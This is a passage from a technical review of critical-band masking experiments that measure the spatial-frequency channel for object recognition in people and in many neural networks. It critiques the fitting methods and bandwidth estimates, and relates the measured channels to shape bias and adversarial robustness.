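| Height of the fitted curve | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Threshold at that level | above 0.16 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | above 0.16 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 reduced people's accuracy to 50 percent in two neighbouring bands. In the other five, people still named most of the pictures correctly under noise twice as strong. Subramanian and colleagues had expected a wide band for such varied pictures, but concluded that people use the same narrow channel for photographs as for letters and gratings. This conclusion is about the channel's width, which is within the range of 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves for letters. The position of the letter channel depends on the number of strokes, which can't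 be counted in a photograph of an object.

### Why the width came out at exactly one octave

The fitted peak lies midway between two bands because their levels are equal. The width at half height is 1.00 octave because the curve has a height of 4 and passes through 2 at both bands, which the researchers spaced one octave apart.

The height of 4 is doubtful. It corresponds to a threshold of 0.02, a quarter of the noise strength recorded in either band, for noise centred on an untested frequency between them. Two equal levels with zeros on both sides are not enough to determine both the height and the width of a Gaussian. A Gaussian with a height of 3 and a bandwidth of 1.3 octaves can pass through the same two levels and miss the neighbouring zeros by less than a tenth of a level.

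The zeros affect the bandwidth estimate even more, because a band gets level 0 whether the strongest noise leaves accuracy at 51 percent or does no harm at all. If the strongest noise had pushed accuracy just below 50 percent in the bands labelled 14 and 112, the levels for the four bands from 14 to 112 would have been 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the same fit would have given a bandwidth of about 2.7 octaves. A difference of a few percentage points in those two conditions could have produced that change.

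Fitting each person separately gave an average bandwidth of 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves, clearly more than the 1.00 from the averaged data. If 0.54 is the standard deviation across the fourteen people, the standard error of their mean is 0.14, so 1.00 is three standard errors below the mean. Averaging usually widens a curve when people's bands lie in slightly different places, but here it gave a narrower one. The rounding could explain this, because a person whose accuracy drops below 50 percent in an outer band gets a wider curve, while the group's average accuracy in that band can stay above 50 percent and count as zero. The individual centre frequencies agreed much better, at 39.13 ± 2.98 cycles per image, though the rounding also makes people look more alike than they are.

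The 50 percent criterion can also hide differences between photographs. Suppose noise in some band made a third of the photographs unrecognizable and had no effect on the rest. An observer who scored 85 percent without noise would still score about 57 percent, so the band would get level 0 even though it was essential for a third of the photographs. People might use a somewhat different band for each photograph, and the method would record only the range that most photographs have in common.

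The width of the noise bands limits how narrow a channel the experiment can reveal. Noise an octave wide impairs recognition whenever any part of it falls within the channel, so the measured curve is wider than the real one. For a bell-shaped channel and noise spread evenly over each octave, a measured width of 1.5 octaves corresponds to a real width of about 1.3. A measured width of one octave is so close to the width of the noise that one can infer little from it about how much narrower the real channel might be.

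People may also have switched channels to avoid the noise, as readers do when the noise on letters is strong. In these photographs, six of the seven bands were always free of noise, and the observers had unlimited time to look for useful information in them. If they could shift away from noise on one side of their usual channel, that noise would impair recognition less, and the channel would appear narrower than it is. The experiment did not include the low-pass and high-pass noise that researchers used to test for switching with letters.

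### Backgrounds and picture size

Unlike a letter on a blank page, an object in a photograph has a background, which might restrict the frequencies that people can use to recognize it. Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024), in *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, reasoned that people may separate an object from its surroundings by using frequencies that the surroundings lack. For example, a dog and the lawn behind it both have very fine detail, so an observer might do better to ignore fine detail that they could use if the lawn weren't there.

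The researchers measured the channel in the sixteen-category task with and without the backgrounds. The median bandwidth rose from 1 octave to roughly 1.5, in the direction they had predicted.

But removing a background also adds information. A dog cut out of a photograph and placed on plain grey has a clean silhouette, which is visible at both coarse and fine frequencies. People may have used more frequencies because more of them had become useful, even if they had never used frequency to separate the dog from its background. An ideal observer could help distinguish the two explanations by showing how much information about the object each band contains before and after the background is removed.

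The median of 1 octave with backgrounds is compatible with the earlier mean of 1.43 octaves if most people had narrow bands and a few had much wider ones. The change within the 2024 experiment is therefore more informative than a comparison of its 1.5 octaves with widths from other experiments.

In 2026 Yancy and colleagues varied the size of the picture. Seven observers saw 1,050 photographs through a square opening 3, 6 or 12 degrees wide. The study again used seven bands of noise and the five strengths used in 2023, including zero. Each picture stayed on the screen for 200 milliseconds, too brief for people to look around it. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to accuracy as noise increased and required the thresholds to follow a Gaussian on an octave scale, so they did not have to round each threshold to a tested strength.

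The measured 1.5-octave band moved with picture size according to the two-thirds power law. When the picture's width increases fourfold, from 3 to 12 degrees, the band's centre frequency falls by a factor of 2.5 in cycles per degree and rises by a factor of 1.6 in cycles per image.

This result reduces a concern about the online experiment, in which people used their own screens and chose how far away to sit. If one person's picture spanned twice the visual angle of another's, the law predicts that their bands would differ by only a third of an octave in cycles per image. Unequal viewing distances would have made the average slightly less precise but could not have shifted it far. It is also reassuring that people used a narrow band even though the pictures appeared too briefly to study.

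Yancy and colleagues report the power law but give no centre frequency for any of the three sizes, and it is unclear which frequencies their noise bands cover. They list a range of 0.2 to 14 cycles per image, which would end well below the 39.6 cycles per image found in 2023. They may have meant cycles per degree, in which case the finest band would be at 42 cycles per image for the smallest picture and 168 for the largest. Their results therefore support a width of about 1.5 octaves but do not show where the band lies in the photograph's range of detail.

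### The 2026 refit

The group's figure for the width changed between 2023 and 2026. Ozcelik, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Revealing spatial-frequency channels in an ensemble encoding model of human fMRI*, still gave the human channel as one octave wide. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, give 1.5 octaves. They mainly studied brain activity, but they got this width by reanalysing, for comparison, the answers of the fourteen people from 2023.

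The new analysis uses accuracy in every condition instead of seven rounded thresholds. Its first step is a sensitivity curve,

$$S(f) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log_2 f - \log_2 \mu)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is now the centre frequency itself and $w$ sets the width in octaves. Noise of standard deviation $n$ in the band at $f$ has an effective strength $D = n\,S(f)$. The model then lets the effect of the noise level off as the noise gets stronger,

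$$E = \frac{(1+\kappa)\,D}{D+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ controls how soon this happens. An S-shaped function converts $E$ into the probability of a correct answer. The researchers choose the parameters that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. A condition in which accuracy drops from 85 to 60 percent now contributes to the estimate, whereas in 2023 it would have counted as no effect.

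The threshold is the noise power, $n^2$, that reduces accuracy to half of what it is without noise. The 2023 criterion was 50 percent correct. People scored well above 80 percent on the noise-free pictures, so half their accuracy is between 40 and 50 percent, slightly below the 2023 criterion. The edges of the channel are the frequencies at which the threshold is twice its minimum. In this model they are $2w\sqrt{\ln 2}$ octaves apart, so a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves means that $w$ is 0.90.

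The edges in 2023 were much more generous. Half the height of the human curve was two levels below its peak, and two levels are a factor of 4 in the standard deviation of the noise, or 16 in its power. Applying each criterion to both curves makes them comparable:

| Human curve, same fourteen people | Width where threshold power is twice the minimum | Width where threshold power is 16 times the minimum |
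|---|---|---|
| 2023 fit to averaged data | 0.44 octaves | **1.00 octave** |
| 2026 refit | **1.5 octaves** | 3.0 octaves |

The widths in bold are the published ones. Under either criterion, the 2026 curve is at least three times as wide as the 2023 curve, although the published widths look similar. The stricter edges used in 2026 should have made the published width smaller, so the new fit must be the reason it grew. The 2023 curve was narrow because it had a high peak between two bands and zeros around them, and the new model does not treat the outer bands as zeros.

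The 2026 width is the better estimate for these fourteen people because it uses more of the data. Its standard error across observers was also too small to show on the researchers' plot, whereas the individual widths in 2023 varied considerably. Yancy and colleagues tested seven other people at controlled sizes and found a similar width with a similar fitting method. All these experiments come from overlapping groups at New York University and use the same kind of photographs, so a test by another laboratory with other pictures would be more informative than another refit.

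### Where the band lies

The position of the channel also changed, and a different fit does not explain this so easily. In 2023 Subramanian and colleagues placed the peak between 28 and 56 cycles per image, with a fitted centre of 39.6. In 2026 Subramanian and colleagues illustrate the channel with a similar grid of noisy pictures and put the peak typically at 14. They also report a centre of 19 cycles per image for the band in which noise disrupts recognition from brain scans, which they say closely matches the band from people's answers. The values 14 and 19 are compatible, because the grid has no column between 14 and 28 and 19 is slightly nearer to 14, but 19 is a full octave below the 2023 centre of 39.6.

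Picture size and viewing distance cannot explain a difference between two analyses of the same answers. The change in the accuracy criterion is also unlikely to explain it. In the supplement to the 2023 paper, Subramanian and colleagues tried a criterion of half the noise-free accuracy on some of their neural networks and got channels very similar to those from the original criterion.

Rounding does not seem to explain the discrepancy either. The 2023 fit implies that it took noise of more than 0.16 to spoil recognition in the band labelled 14, but no more than 0.08 in the band labelled 56. A 2026-style curve centred on 19 with a width of 1.5 octaves gives the reverse order, with a threshold about four times as high at 56 as at 14. Rounding would not reverse a difference this large. Either the two analyses assigned different frequencies to the same noise, or the accuracies they used differed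 in some other way.

If the 2023 band labels are one octave too high, that would explain the difference between the two estimates, since halving 39.6 gives 19.8 cycles per image, close to the 19 reported in 2026. The 2023 labels are in doubt because the supplement puts the finest band at 112 to 224 cycles per image, which is too high for a 224-pixel picture, and the methods section in one place gives 128 instead of 112 for that band. If the labels mark the upper edges of the bands, the two bands where noise did the most harm run from 14 to 28 and from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and their midpoint on an octave scale is 28.

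That correction alone does not reconcile the two analyses, because the 2026 paper lists the same seven labels, including 112, as the approximate centres of its bands. If the labels are too high in both papers, both positions move down and the gap between them remains. The main text of the 2026 paper does not explain why the position changed, and misnumbered bands are only one possible cause. The accuracy in each of the 29 conditions and the Fourier spectrum of the noise that people actually saw would settle the question.

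The evidence that the channel is narrow is better than the evidence for any exact width. With the edges set at twice the minimum noise power, a reasonable range for the width is one to two octaves, and 1.5 is the best single figure. The channel's position is uncertain by about an octave. At 39.6 cycles per image, one light or dark stripe is about 3 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, a little finer than the tabby cat's 4-pixel stripes. At 19 cycles it is about 6 pixels wide, between the widths of the cat's stripes and its 8-pixel ear. For comparisons with the networks tested in 2023, 39.6 is the figure to use because the networks' positions come from the same labels and fit.

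## The same masking test on 76 neural networks

Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 neural networks on the same noisy photographs they showed the fourteen people, and fitted the same kind of curve to the thresholds. They report that the networks' channels are 2 to 4 times as wide as the human channel measured in 2023. Noise at frequencies that people don't rely on would therefore make a network misidentify an object without affecting a person's answer.

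### The networks and how they answered

Most of the networks came from two public collections, torchvision, which is part of the programming toolkit PyTorch, and modelvshuman, a benchmark for comparing networks with people. The majority are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, such as the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families. The set also contains larger convolutional networks trained on far more images, vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training. One network, VOneNet, has a first layer modelled on the primary visual cortex. The researchers did not train any of the networks further for the task.

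Each network gave a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the researchers averaged these within each of the sixteen everyday categories. Averaging rather than summing can matter when images are noisy. Suppose "dog" contains 100 breeds and "knife" contains only one category. If a network spreads 90 percent of its probability evenly over the breeds and puts 2 percent on the knife, the average for dog is 0.9 percent, so the network's answer is "knife". This correction is right if the network's probabilities are accurate, because dogs were 100 times as common as knives in training but are about equally common in the test. But noise can make the probabilities inaccurate, and averaging may then turn a reasonable guess into an error.

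The source collections held 88 networks. Twelve scored below 50 percent on the greyscale, low-contrast photographs before any noise was added, so they had no threshold to measure. Subramanian and colleagues list them as AlexNet, two SqueezeNets, a small ShuffleNet, three BagNets, two SelecSLS networks and the three ResNet-50s with the most adversarial training. For the other 76, removing colour and lowering contrast made little difference to accuracy. But without the usual preprocessing, which rescales pixel values by the mean and variance of ImageNet, only 20 of the 76 scored above 50 percent on noise-free pictures.

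Each network saw about as many photographs per condition as one person did, so its accuracy near the criterion has the same standard error, about 9 percentage points. Each network's result comes from a single observer, unlike the human average, but the researchers could have reduced the error by showing each network thousands of photographs per condition.

### Wider channels around a similar centre

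ResNet-50 is a typical case. Its fitted curve has a height $A$ of 3.51, a mean $\mu$ of 4.49 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.69, which give

$$\text{centre frequency} = 1.75 \times 2^{4.49} \approx 39 \text{ cycles per image}$$

$$\text{bandwidth} = 2 \times 1.69 \times \sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 4.0 \text{ octaves}$$

ResNet-50's curve is much wider than the human curve, though their centres are almost the same. The 2023 analysis puts the human centre at 39.6 cycles per image. At half height, the human curve runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and ResNet-50's runs from about 10 to about 156.

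In the masking test, the typical network uses a frequency band that is centred slightly lower than the human band and extends further in both directions. Across the networks in the supplement's table, the centres run from about 23 to 56 cycles per image, with a median of 33, and only ten lie above the 2023 human value. These results don't support the common summary that networks rely on high frequencies and people on low ones.

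The upper edges of the networks' channels are less certain than the lower ones. ResNet-50's upper edge, at 156 cycles per image, lies beyond the experiment's finest band of noise, labeled 112. The same is true of about 60 of the networks in the table. Noise in the finest band impairs these networks, so they use finer detail than people do. But their upper edges are extrapolated from the shape of the Gaussian, and the picture's pixels can't carry much detail that fine.

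### The levels behind the curves

The researchers rounded the networks' thresholds to the same five levels as people's, from 0 (above 0.16) to 4 (0.02). It is possible to work backwards from a published fit to a set of levels that produces it:

| Observer | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 | Bandwidth from the fit (octaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, averaged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
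| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8.9 |

In the bands labelled 7, 14 and 112, noise of 0.08 reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 50 percent, while people still pass at 0.16. This is the experiment's best evidence that networks are vulnerable outside the human band, because it does not depend on a curve. The network closest to people is EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained partly on labels produced by another network (a method called Noisy Student). It fails in one more band than people do, and in the two bands where both fail, it tolerates half as much noise.

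Comparing people and networks on peak noise sensitivity gives the wrong order. ResNet-50 is more sensitive to noise than people in five of the seven bands, and both get level 0 in the two coarsest bands, but its peak noise sensitivity is 0.71, against 1.00 for people. The human figure is higher only because the fitted human curve rises to 4 between two bands where the measured level was 2.

Rounding also hides differences between networks. The table lists 74 different networks but only 34 different fits, and 56 of the networks share a fit with at least one other. ResNet-50 has the same height, mean and standard deviation, to two decimals, as ResNet-101, DarkNet-53, DPN-98, a ResNet-50 trained on a much larger collection of weakly labelled pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary and style-transferred photographs. These six may have similar channels, but the experiment could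 not have detected moderate differences between them, because a network whose threshold in some band is just over 0.04 gets the same level as one whose threshold is just under 0.08.

The uncertainty of a single width is also large. The standard error of $\sigma$ for ResNet-50 is 0.36, which makes its bandwidth 4.0 ± 0.8 octaves. That is precise enough to separate it from a human width of 1.0, but not to rank it against ResNet-152 or most of the other networks.

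### A range that the table doesn't match

In the main text of the 2023 paper, network bandwidths range from 2.30 octaves, for the vision transformer ViT-B, to 5.98 octaves, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an $L_2$ attack size of 1. Neither end of this range matches the supplement. The supplement's table lists a $\sigma$ of 1.49 for ViT-B, which is 3.5 octaves. The narrowest network in the table is EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student training, at about 2.3 octaves, so the 2.30 figure may belong to that network instead. The ResNet-50 is not in the table, and the supplement lists it among the twelve excluded networks.

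The list of networks has 75 rows for a claimed 76 networks, and one network appears twice. Three of the listed networks (SqueezeNet 1.0, BagNet-33 and one SelecSLS) are also on the exclusion list. Elsewhere the supplement gives the number of source networks as 86 instead of 88.

These look like bookkeeping errors, and most wouldn't change the result, but they do affect the headline claim of "2 to 4 times as wide." In the table as it stands, the median bandwidth is 4.2 octaves, and 45 of the 74 networks have bandwidths above 4 octaves, so the claim describes only the other 29. Without the three networks that should have been excluded, the median is 4.0 octaves and the widest is 6.4.

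### Networks that start near 50 percent

A more serious problem is that the 50 percent criterion treats accurate and inaccurate networks differently. An accurate network must lose many points to reach 50 percent, but one that scores 54 percent on clean pictures needs to lose only 4. A little noise in almost any band will cause that loss, so the network's channel looks wide even if its underlying filter is narrow.

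Take two invented networks with exactly the same filter. Both are most sensitive to noise in the band labelled 28, and their sensitivity halves with every octave away from it, so noise of 0.08 in the band labelled 14 does as much harm as noise of 0.04 in the band labelled 28. In both, noise in the most sensitive band leaves the following share of the noise-free accuracy:

| Noise strength | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
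|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accuracy that remains | 97% | 90% | 78% | 48% | 20% |

The only difference is that network A scores 86 percent on clean pictures and network B scores 54. Network A is still at 67 percent with noise of 0.04 and drops to 41 at 0.08. Network B is already below 50 percent at 0.02. Working through the seven bands gives these levels:

| Network | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 | Fitted bandwidth (octaves) |
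|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 86% without noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| B, 54% without noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4.1 |

The same filter measures more than twice as wide in the weaker network. This is about as large as the experiment's reported difference between people and many of the networks.

Something like this clearly happened at the wide end of the real table. SqueezeNet 1.0 and BagNet-33 have the two widest channels, at 8.9 and 7.7 octaves, and both are among the networks that, according to the supplement, score below 50 percent on clean low-contrast pictures. SqueezeNet's levels suggest that even the weakest noise dropped it below the threshold in five of the seven bands. Level 4 is the highest the scale allows, so a network this sensitive gets a flat-topped profile, which only a very broad Gaussian can fit. The network with the widest channel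 of those named in the main text is also on the exclusion list. The narrow end includes EfficientNet-L2 and the large vision transformer, which are among the most accurate networks in the set.

One remedy is to set the criterion at half of each network's noise-free accuracy, which Subramanian and colleagues tried on some of their networks. In the invented example, this solves the problem completely, giving both networks network A's levels. The researchers kept the 50 percent criterion because a normalized accuracy means something different for each network. The channels hardly changed in their check, which is reassuring for networks that start at 80 percent, where the two criteria are nearly the same. The check would be more informative about the problem if it covered the networks that start between 50 and 60 percent.

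### People and networks with the same edges

The factor of 2 to 4 also depends on the human width in the denominator, and that has changed. The 2026 refit of the same fourteen people gave 1.5 octaves, with much stricter edges than in 2023. To compare like with like, the edges of the networks' curves have to go in the same place:

| Curve | Width where threshold power is twice the minimum | Width where threshold power is 16 times the minimum |
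|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 fit | 0.44 octaves | 1.0 octave |
| People, 2026 refit | 1.5 octaves | 3.0 octaves |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student, 2023 fit | 1.1 octaves | 2.5 octaves |
| ResNet-50, 2023 fit | 1.9 octaves | 4.4 octaves |

ResNet-50's curve is more than four times as wide as the 2023 human curve, but between 1.2 and 1.5 times as wide as the 2026 human curve. The narrowest network's curve is narrower than the 2026 human curve.

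This comparison is imperfect because the networks' widths still come from rounded thresholds, while the newer human width does not. Refitting the network data in the same way would allow a fair comparison. The networks' widths would probably change less than the human width did, because the 2023 fit treated fewer of the networks' bands as unaffected by noise.

ResNet-50 would still fail in bands where people don't, but a good part of the fourfold difference probably comes from how the human curve was fitted.

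### What an ideal observer would use

A wide channel need not be a defect in a network, because useful information about objects is spread over many octaves and the network might be using more of it than people do. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) tested this idea against the alternative that networks would do better with narrower, human-like channels.

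They chose 18 networks, one from each family of architectures in PyTorch, and had them sort ImageNet's validation photographs, 50 per category, into all 1,000 categories. They measured thresholds in filtered noise for the networks and for five ideal observers. The networks' channels averaged about two octaves. That is half the median in the 2023 table but close to the 1.9 octaves for ResNet-50 under the stricter definition of a channel's edges, so the difference between the two experiments may come more from how they define those edges than from the networks.

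The ideal observers had low-pass channels. They were most sensitive to noise at the coarsest frequencies, and their sensitivity fell off as one over frequency. Solomon and Pelli had found a low-pass ideal observer for letters too. The pattern makes sense for photographs because the strength of natural images also falls roughly as one over frequency, and two photographs differ most in their coarse components.

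Networks, like people, are less sensitive to noise at coarse frequencies than in the middle of their range. They therefore make little use of the most informative part of the picture, and Peiris and colleagues conclude that networks do not exploit the whole range of informative frequencies. This rules out the idea that a wide channel is a sign of near-optimal use of the picture. The weaker claim that a network uses more of the available information than a person does could still be true, because the experiment compared networks with ideal observers, not with people. The result doesn't support the opposite view either. If the best possible observer has a low-pass channel, a narrow band in the middle isn't what makes an observer good at recognizing objects in noise.

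In white noise, the networks' efficiency was about 0.007 percent, which means a network needed about 120 times as much contrast as an ideal observer. For comparison, *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low pass filtered objects* (Braje, Tjan and Legge, 1995) cites efficiencies of 2.7 to 7.8 percent for people recognizing simple three-dimensional objects in noise.

The two figures come from very different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the difference between people and networks. If the ideal observer's list of possible pictures is the set of test photographs, it has in effect memorized them all, whereas a network has never seen them. Much of the network's shortfall could then come from not knowing the particular pictures. Convolutional networks can be highly efficient on simpler problems. Reith and Wandell (2019) found that a ResNet-18 matched the ideal observer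 at detecting known patterns in noise, including gratings and faces.

### Newer networks that do better than people in noise

The 76 networks were a fair sample of those popular when the researchers chose them, but the result did not hold for long. Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) reported in *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* that a considerable number of newer networks outperform people in band-limited noise. They attribute this to larger networks, altered training pictures, and the richer information in large datasets, especially those that pair pictures with text.

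Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, give a fuller account, applying the 2023 procedure to more than 1,200 networks. Larger networks had narrower bandwidths, and the trend line reaches one octave at about 31 billion parameters. Networks trained on ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, had clearly narrower channels than the others.

A few related networks show how much the training matters:

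| Network | Training | Bandwidth (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures with captions | 2.76 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | pictures with captions | 2.89 |
| the same | then ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 3.75 |
| the same | then about 12,000 categories, then 1,000 | 2.50 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16 | with CLIP as a guide, then 1,000 categories | 2.11 |
| the same | with CLIP as a guide, then about 22,000 categories and 1,000 | 0.83 |

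CLIP and OpenCLIP learn to match pictures with their captions. BEiT-V2 learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture, with CLIP's output as part of the target. The last network in the table has a narrower channel than the 2023 human channel, although it is a ViT-L with about 300 million parameters, far fewer than 31 billion. Channel width is therefore only loosely related to network size, and the choice of training data can matter more than a hundredfold increase in parameters.

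It is unclear how closely these widths reflect the networks' filters. The procedure uses the same five noise levels and 50 percent criterion, so the low-baseline problem works in reverse. A very accurate network stays above 50 percent in most bands even under the strongest noise, so it scores zero in those bands and its measured channel is narrow. A network that stayed above 50 percent in every band would have no measurable channel. Because the noise is an octave wide, a width of 0.83 octaves means little more than that noise spoiled recognition in one or two neighbouring bands. The narrowing with size is therefore likely to be due in part to higher accuracy.

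But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Training OpenCLIP further on ImageNet's 1,000 categories raised its average accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures from 69 to 72 percent, and its channel widened by almost an octave. The measurements also vary for reasons unrelated to training method. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues report 3.51 octaves for a ViT-L/16, and the 2023 table lists 3.04 for a network of the same design.

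Across all the networks, those with narrower channels tended to be more accurate on the 17 sets. The correlation between channel width and accuracy was −0.4, which accounts for 16 percent of the variance. Part of this correlation is to be expected, because a network that resists noise will tend to show a narrow channel in the masking test and will also do well on the twelve sets made up of pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar changes.

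### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, have had less of this testing. The nearest equivalent is *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* by Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025). They showed eight open models patches of band-limited noise at different contrasts and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They calculated each model's contrast sensitivity at each frequency from the contrast at which it answered "yes" half the time.

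They then took two of the models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, and had them classify photographs from ten ImageNet categories with noise in one frequency band at a time. The noise had the same variance in every band. Both models lost the most accuracy where their contrast sensitivity was highest, and removing those frequencies from the photographs did the most harm as well. (The paper calls the added noise adversarial, but it is random and not computed from the model's weights.)

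Contrast sensitivity predicts the harmful band in these models, and it is also one of the leading explanations for the position of the letter channel in people. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two models of one family, both small by the standards of late 2026, and the contrast sensitivity curves changed with the wording of the question. In some models, replacing "pattern" with a near-synonym changed many of the answers. The experiment also can't show whether these models use a wider band than people, because it gives no bandwidth in octaves and has no human observers in the same noise.

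*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the errors of vision-language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers with those of people. Its distortions include uniform noise, but this covers all frequencies at once, so it can't locate a channel either. The width of the band is still unknown for the kind of model that most people now use. Measuring it would require only the 2023 photographs, a finer set of noise strengths and a criterion tied to each model's own accuracy.

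## Whether the 76 networks' bands track shape bias and adversarial robustness

If a wide channel makes a network rely on texture or makes it easy to attack, the networks with the narrowest channels should have the highest shape bias and the best accuracy under attack. In 2023 Subramanian and colleagues tested this on their 76 networks. They measured shape bias on the existing cue-conflict images, and adversarial robustness on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. They fitted straight lines to predict each score from the channel's width, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity.

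The share of variance explained measures how well such a line fits. It is 0 percent if the line predicts no better than the average score would, and 100 percent if every network falls exactly on the line.

### Narrower channels and higher shape bias

Channel width alone explains 29 percent of the variance in shape bias among the 76 networks, and networks with narrower channels tend to have a higher shape bias (slope −0.22 ± 0.04). Width, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together explain 51 percent, far more than the 4 percent or so that three irrelevant predictors would explain by chance on average.

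The plot's width axis is logarithmic, so the slope is probably the change in shape bias per doubling of width. If so, a network with a 2-octave channel would score 0.22 higher in shape bias than one with a 4-octave channel.

Most of the networks have a shape bias between 0.1 and 0.2. The families with clearly higher scores are the vision transformers (ViT), the BiT networks, which are large convolutional networks trained on 14 million pictures, and the Noisy Student network. The fits in Subramanian and colleagues' supplement give these channels:

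| Observer | Width (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) | Upper edge (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 fit | 1.0 | 40 | 56 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 2.3 | 32 | 71 |
| ViT-L | 3.0 | 33 | 93 |
| ViT-B | 3.5 | 34 | 116 |
| ViT-S | 4.2 | 36 | 155 |
| BiT, five networks | 3.9 to 4.6 | 24 to 29 | 92 to 140 |
| ResNet-50, for comparison | 4.0 | 39 | 156 |

Noisy Student and the two larger vision transformers fit the trend. The BiT networks don't, because their channels are about as wide as the median network's. They have a lower centre frequency and a lower peak noise sensitivity than most networks, which helps explain why adding those two properties raises the explained variance so much.

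A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred photographs also fits poorly with a link between channel width and shape bias. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues introduced this training in 2018 to increase shape bias by making texture an unreliable cue. The network's channel is 3.7 octaves wide, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of either width.

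People have the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias, 0.99, which Subramanian and colleagues count as further support for the trend. But the trend line does not predict the human score. ResNet-50 has a shape bias of about 0.22, which is 0.77 below the human score. If the line's slope is per doubling of channel width, narrowing ResNet-50's channel from 4 octaves to 1 would raise its shape bias by 0.44. With the human width from the 2026 refit (3.0 octaves, against 4.4 for ResNet-50 with the same edges), width would account for only about 0.12 of the 0.77.

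Training data could also produce the trend without any effect of width. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found that larger training sets improved accuracy on altered pictures more than anything else did. The most shape-biased families include many networks trained on such sets, and the fixed 50 percent criterion tends to give more accurate networks a narrower measured channel. Because networks from one family resemble each other, the 76 networks also amount to fewer than 76 independent observations, so the standard error of 0.04 is probably too small.

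### Why texture might depend on high frequencies

To explain how a channel could affect shape bias, Subramanian and colleagues cite an experiment on how people perceive texture. In *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, Lieber, Lee and colleagues (2023) synthesized images with the statistical structure of photographed textures, and noise images that matched them in power at every frequency but lacked that structure. They weakened the structure until three observers could only just tell texture from noise.

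Blur made the task harder, and each additional octave of fine detail between 10 and 100 cycles per image doubled the observers' sensitivity on average. A computer model that judged the images from their statistics showed the same doubling, so Lieber and colleagues attribute it to the information in the images rather than to any preference of the visual system. Features an octave finer are half as large in each direction, so four times as many fit into the image, and averaging over four times as many samples halves the random error.

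This suggests that the upper edge of the channel should matter most for texture:

$$\text{upper edge} = \text{centre frequency} \times 2^{\,\text{bandwidth}/2}$$

Raising a channel's centre frequency by an octave raises its upper edge by an octave, while widening the channel by an octave with the centre fixed raises the upper edge by only half an octave. If texture information drives shape bias, an octave of centre frequency should therefore affect it twice as much as an octave of width. Extending a channel only towards lower frequencies should add almost nothing to a network's use of texture.

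The shape-biased families fit this explanation better than one based on width alone. All nine networks from these families in the supplement, including the BiT networks, have an upper edge below ResNet-50's. But most of the 76 networks' upper edges are extrapolated. Subramanian and colleagues also don't report the coefficients of their three-property model, which would show whether centre frequency counts for twice as much as width.

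Even if the upper edge is what matters, people's shape bias needs some other explanation, because people can see fine texture and still name an object by its shape. Lieber and colleagues' observers could use texture detail up to about 11 cycles per degree. In a picture 10 degrees wide, that is 110 cycles per image, nearly twice the upper edge of the human object channel in the 2023 fit.

Another limitation of the experiment is that telling structured texture from noise is a different task from recognizing elephant skin and answering "elephant". Lieber and colleagues showed that high frequencies are necessary for high sensitivity, but always presented them with lower ones, so they could not test whether high frequencies alone are sufficient.

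### Robust networks with wider channels

Across all 76 networks, adversarial robustness is significantly related to the channel's peak noise sensitivity, but not to its width or centre frequency.

Subramanian and colleagues then separated the adversarially trained networks from the rest. Among the rest, networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate under attack. But most of these networks resist attack very poorly, so their accuracy under attack varies little. The researchers suspect that both groups lie on one S-shaped curve, with the ordinary networks on its flat bottom and the strongly adversarially trained ones on its steep part.

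The adversarially trained group consists of ResNet-50s from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). They differ in the $L_2$ size of the attacks used in training, with ten sizes from 0 to 5. In this group, the three channel properties explain 66 percent of the variance in robustness, and networks with wider channels and higher peak noise sensitivity are more robust.

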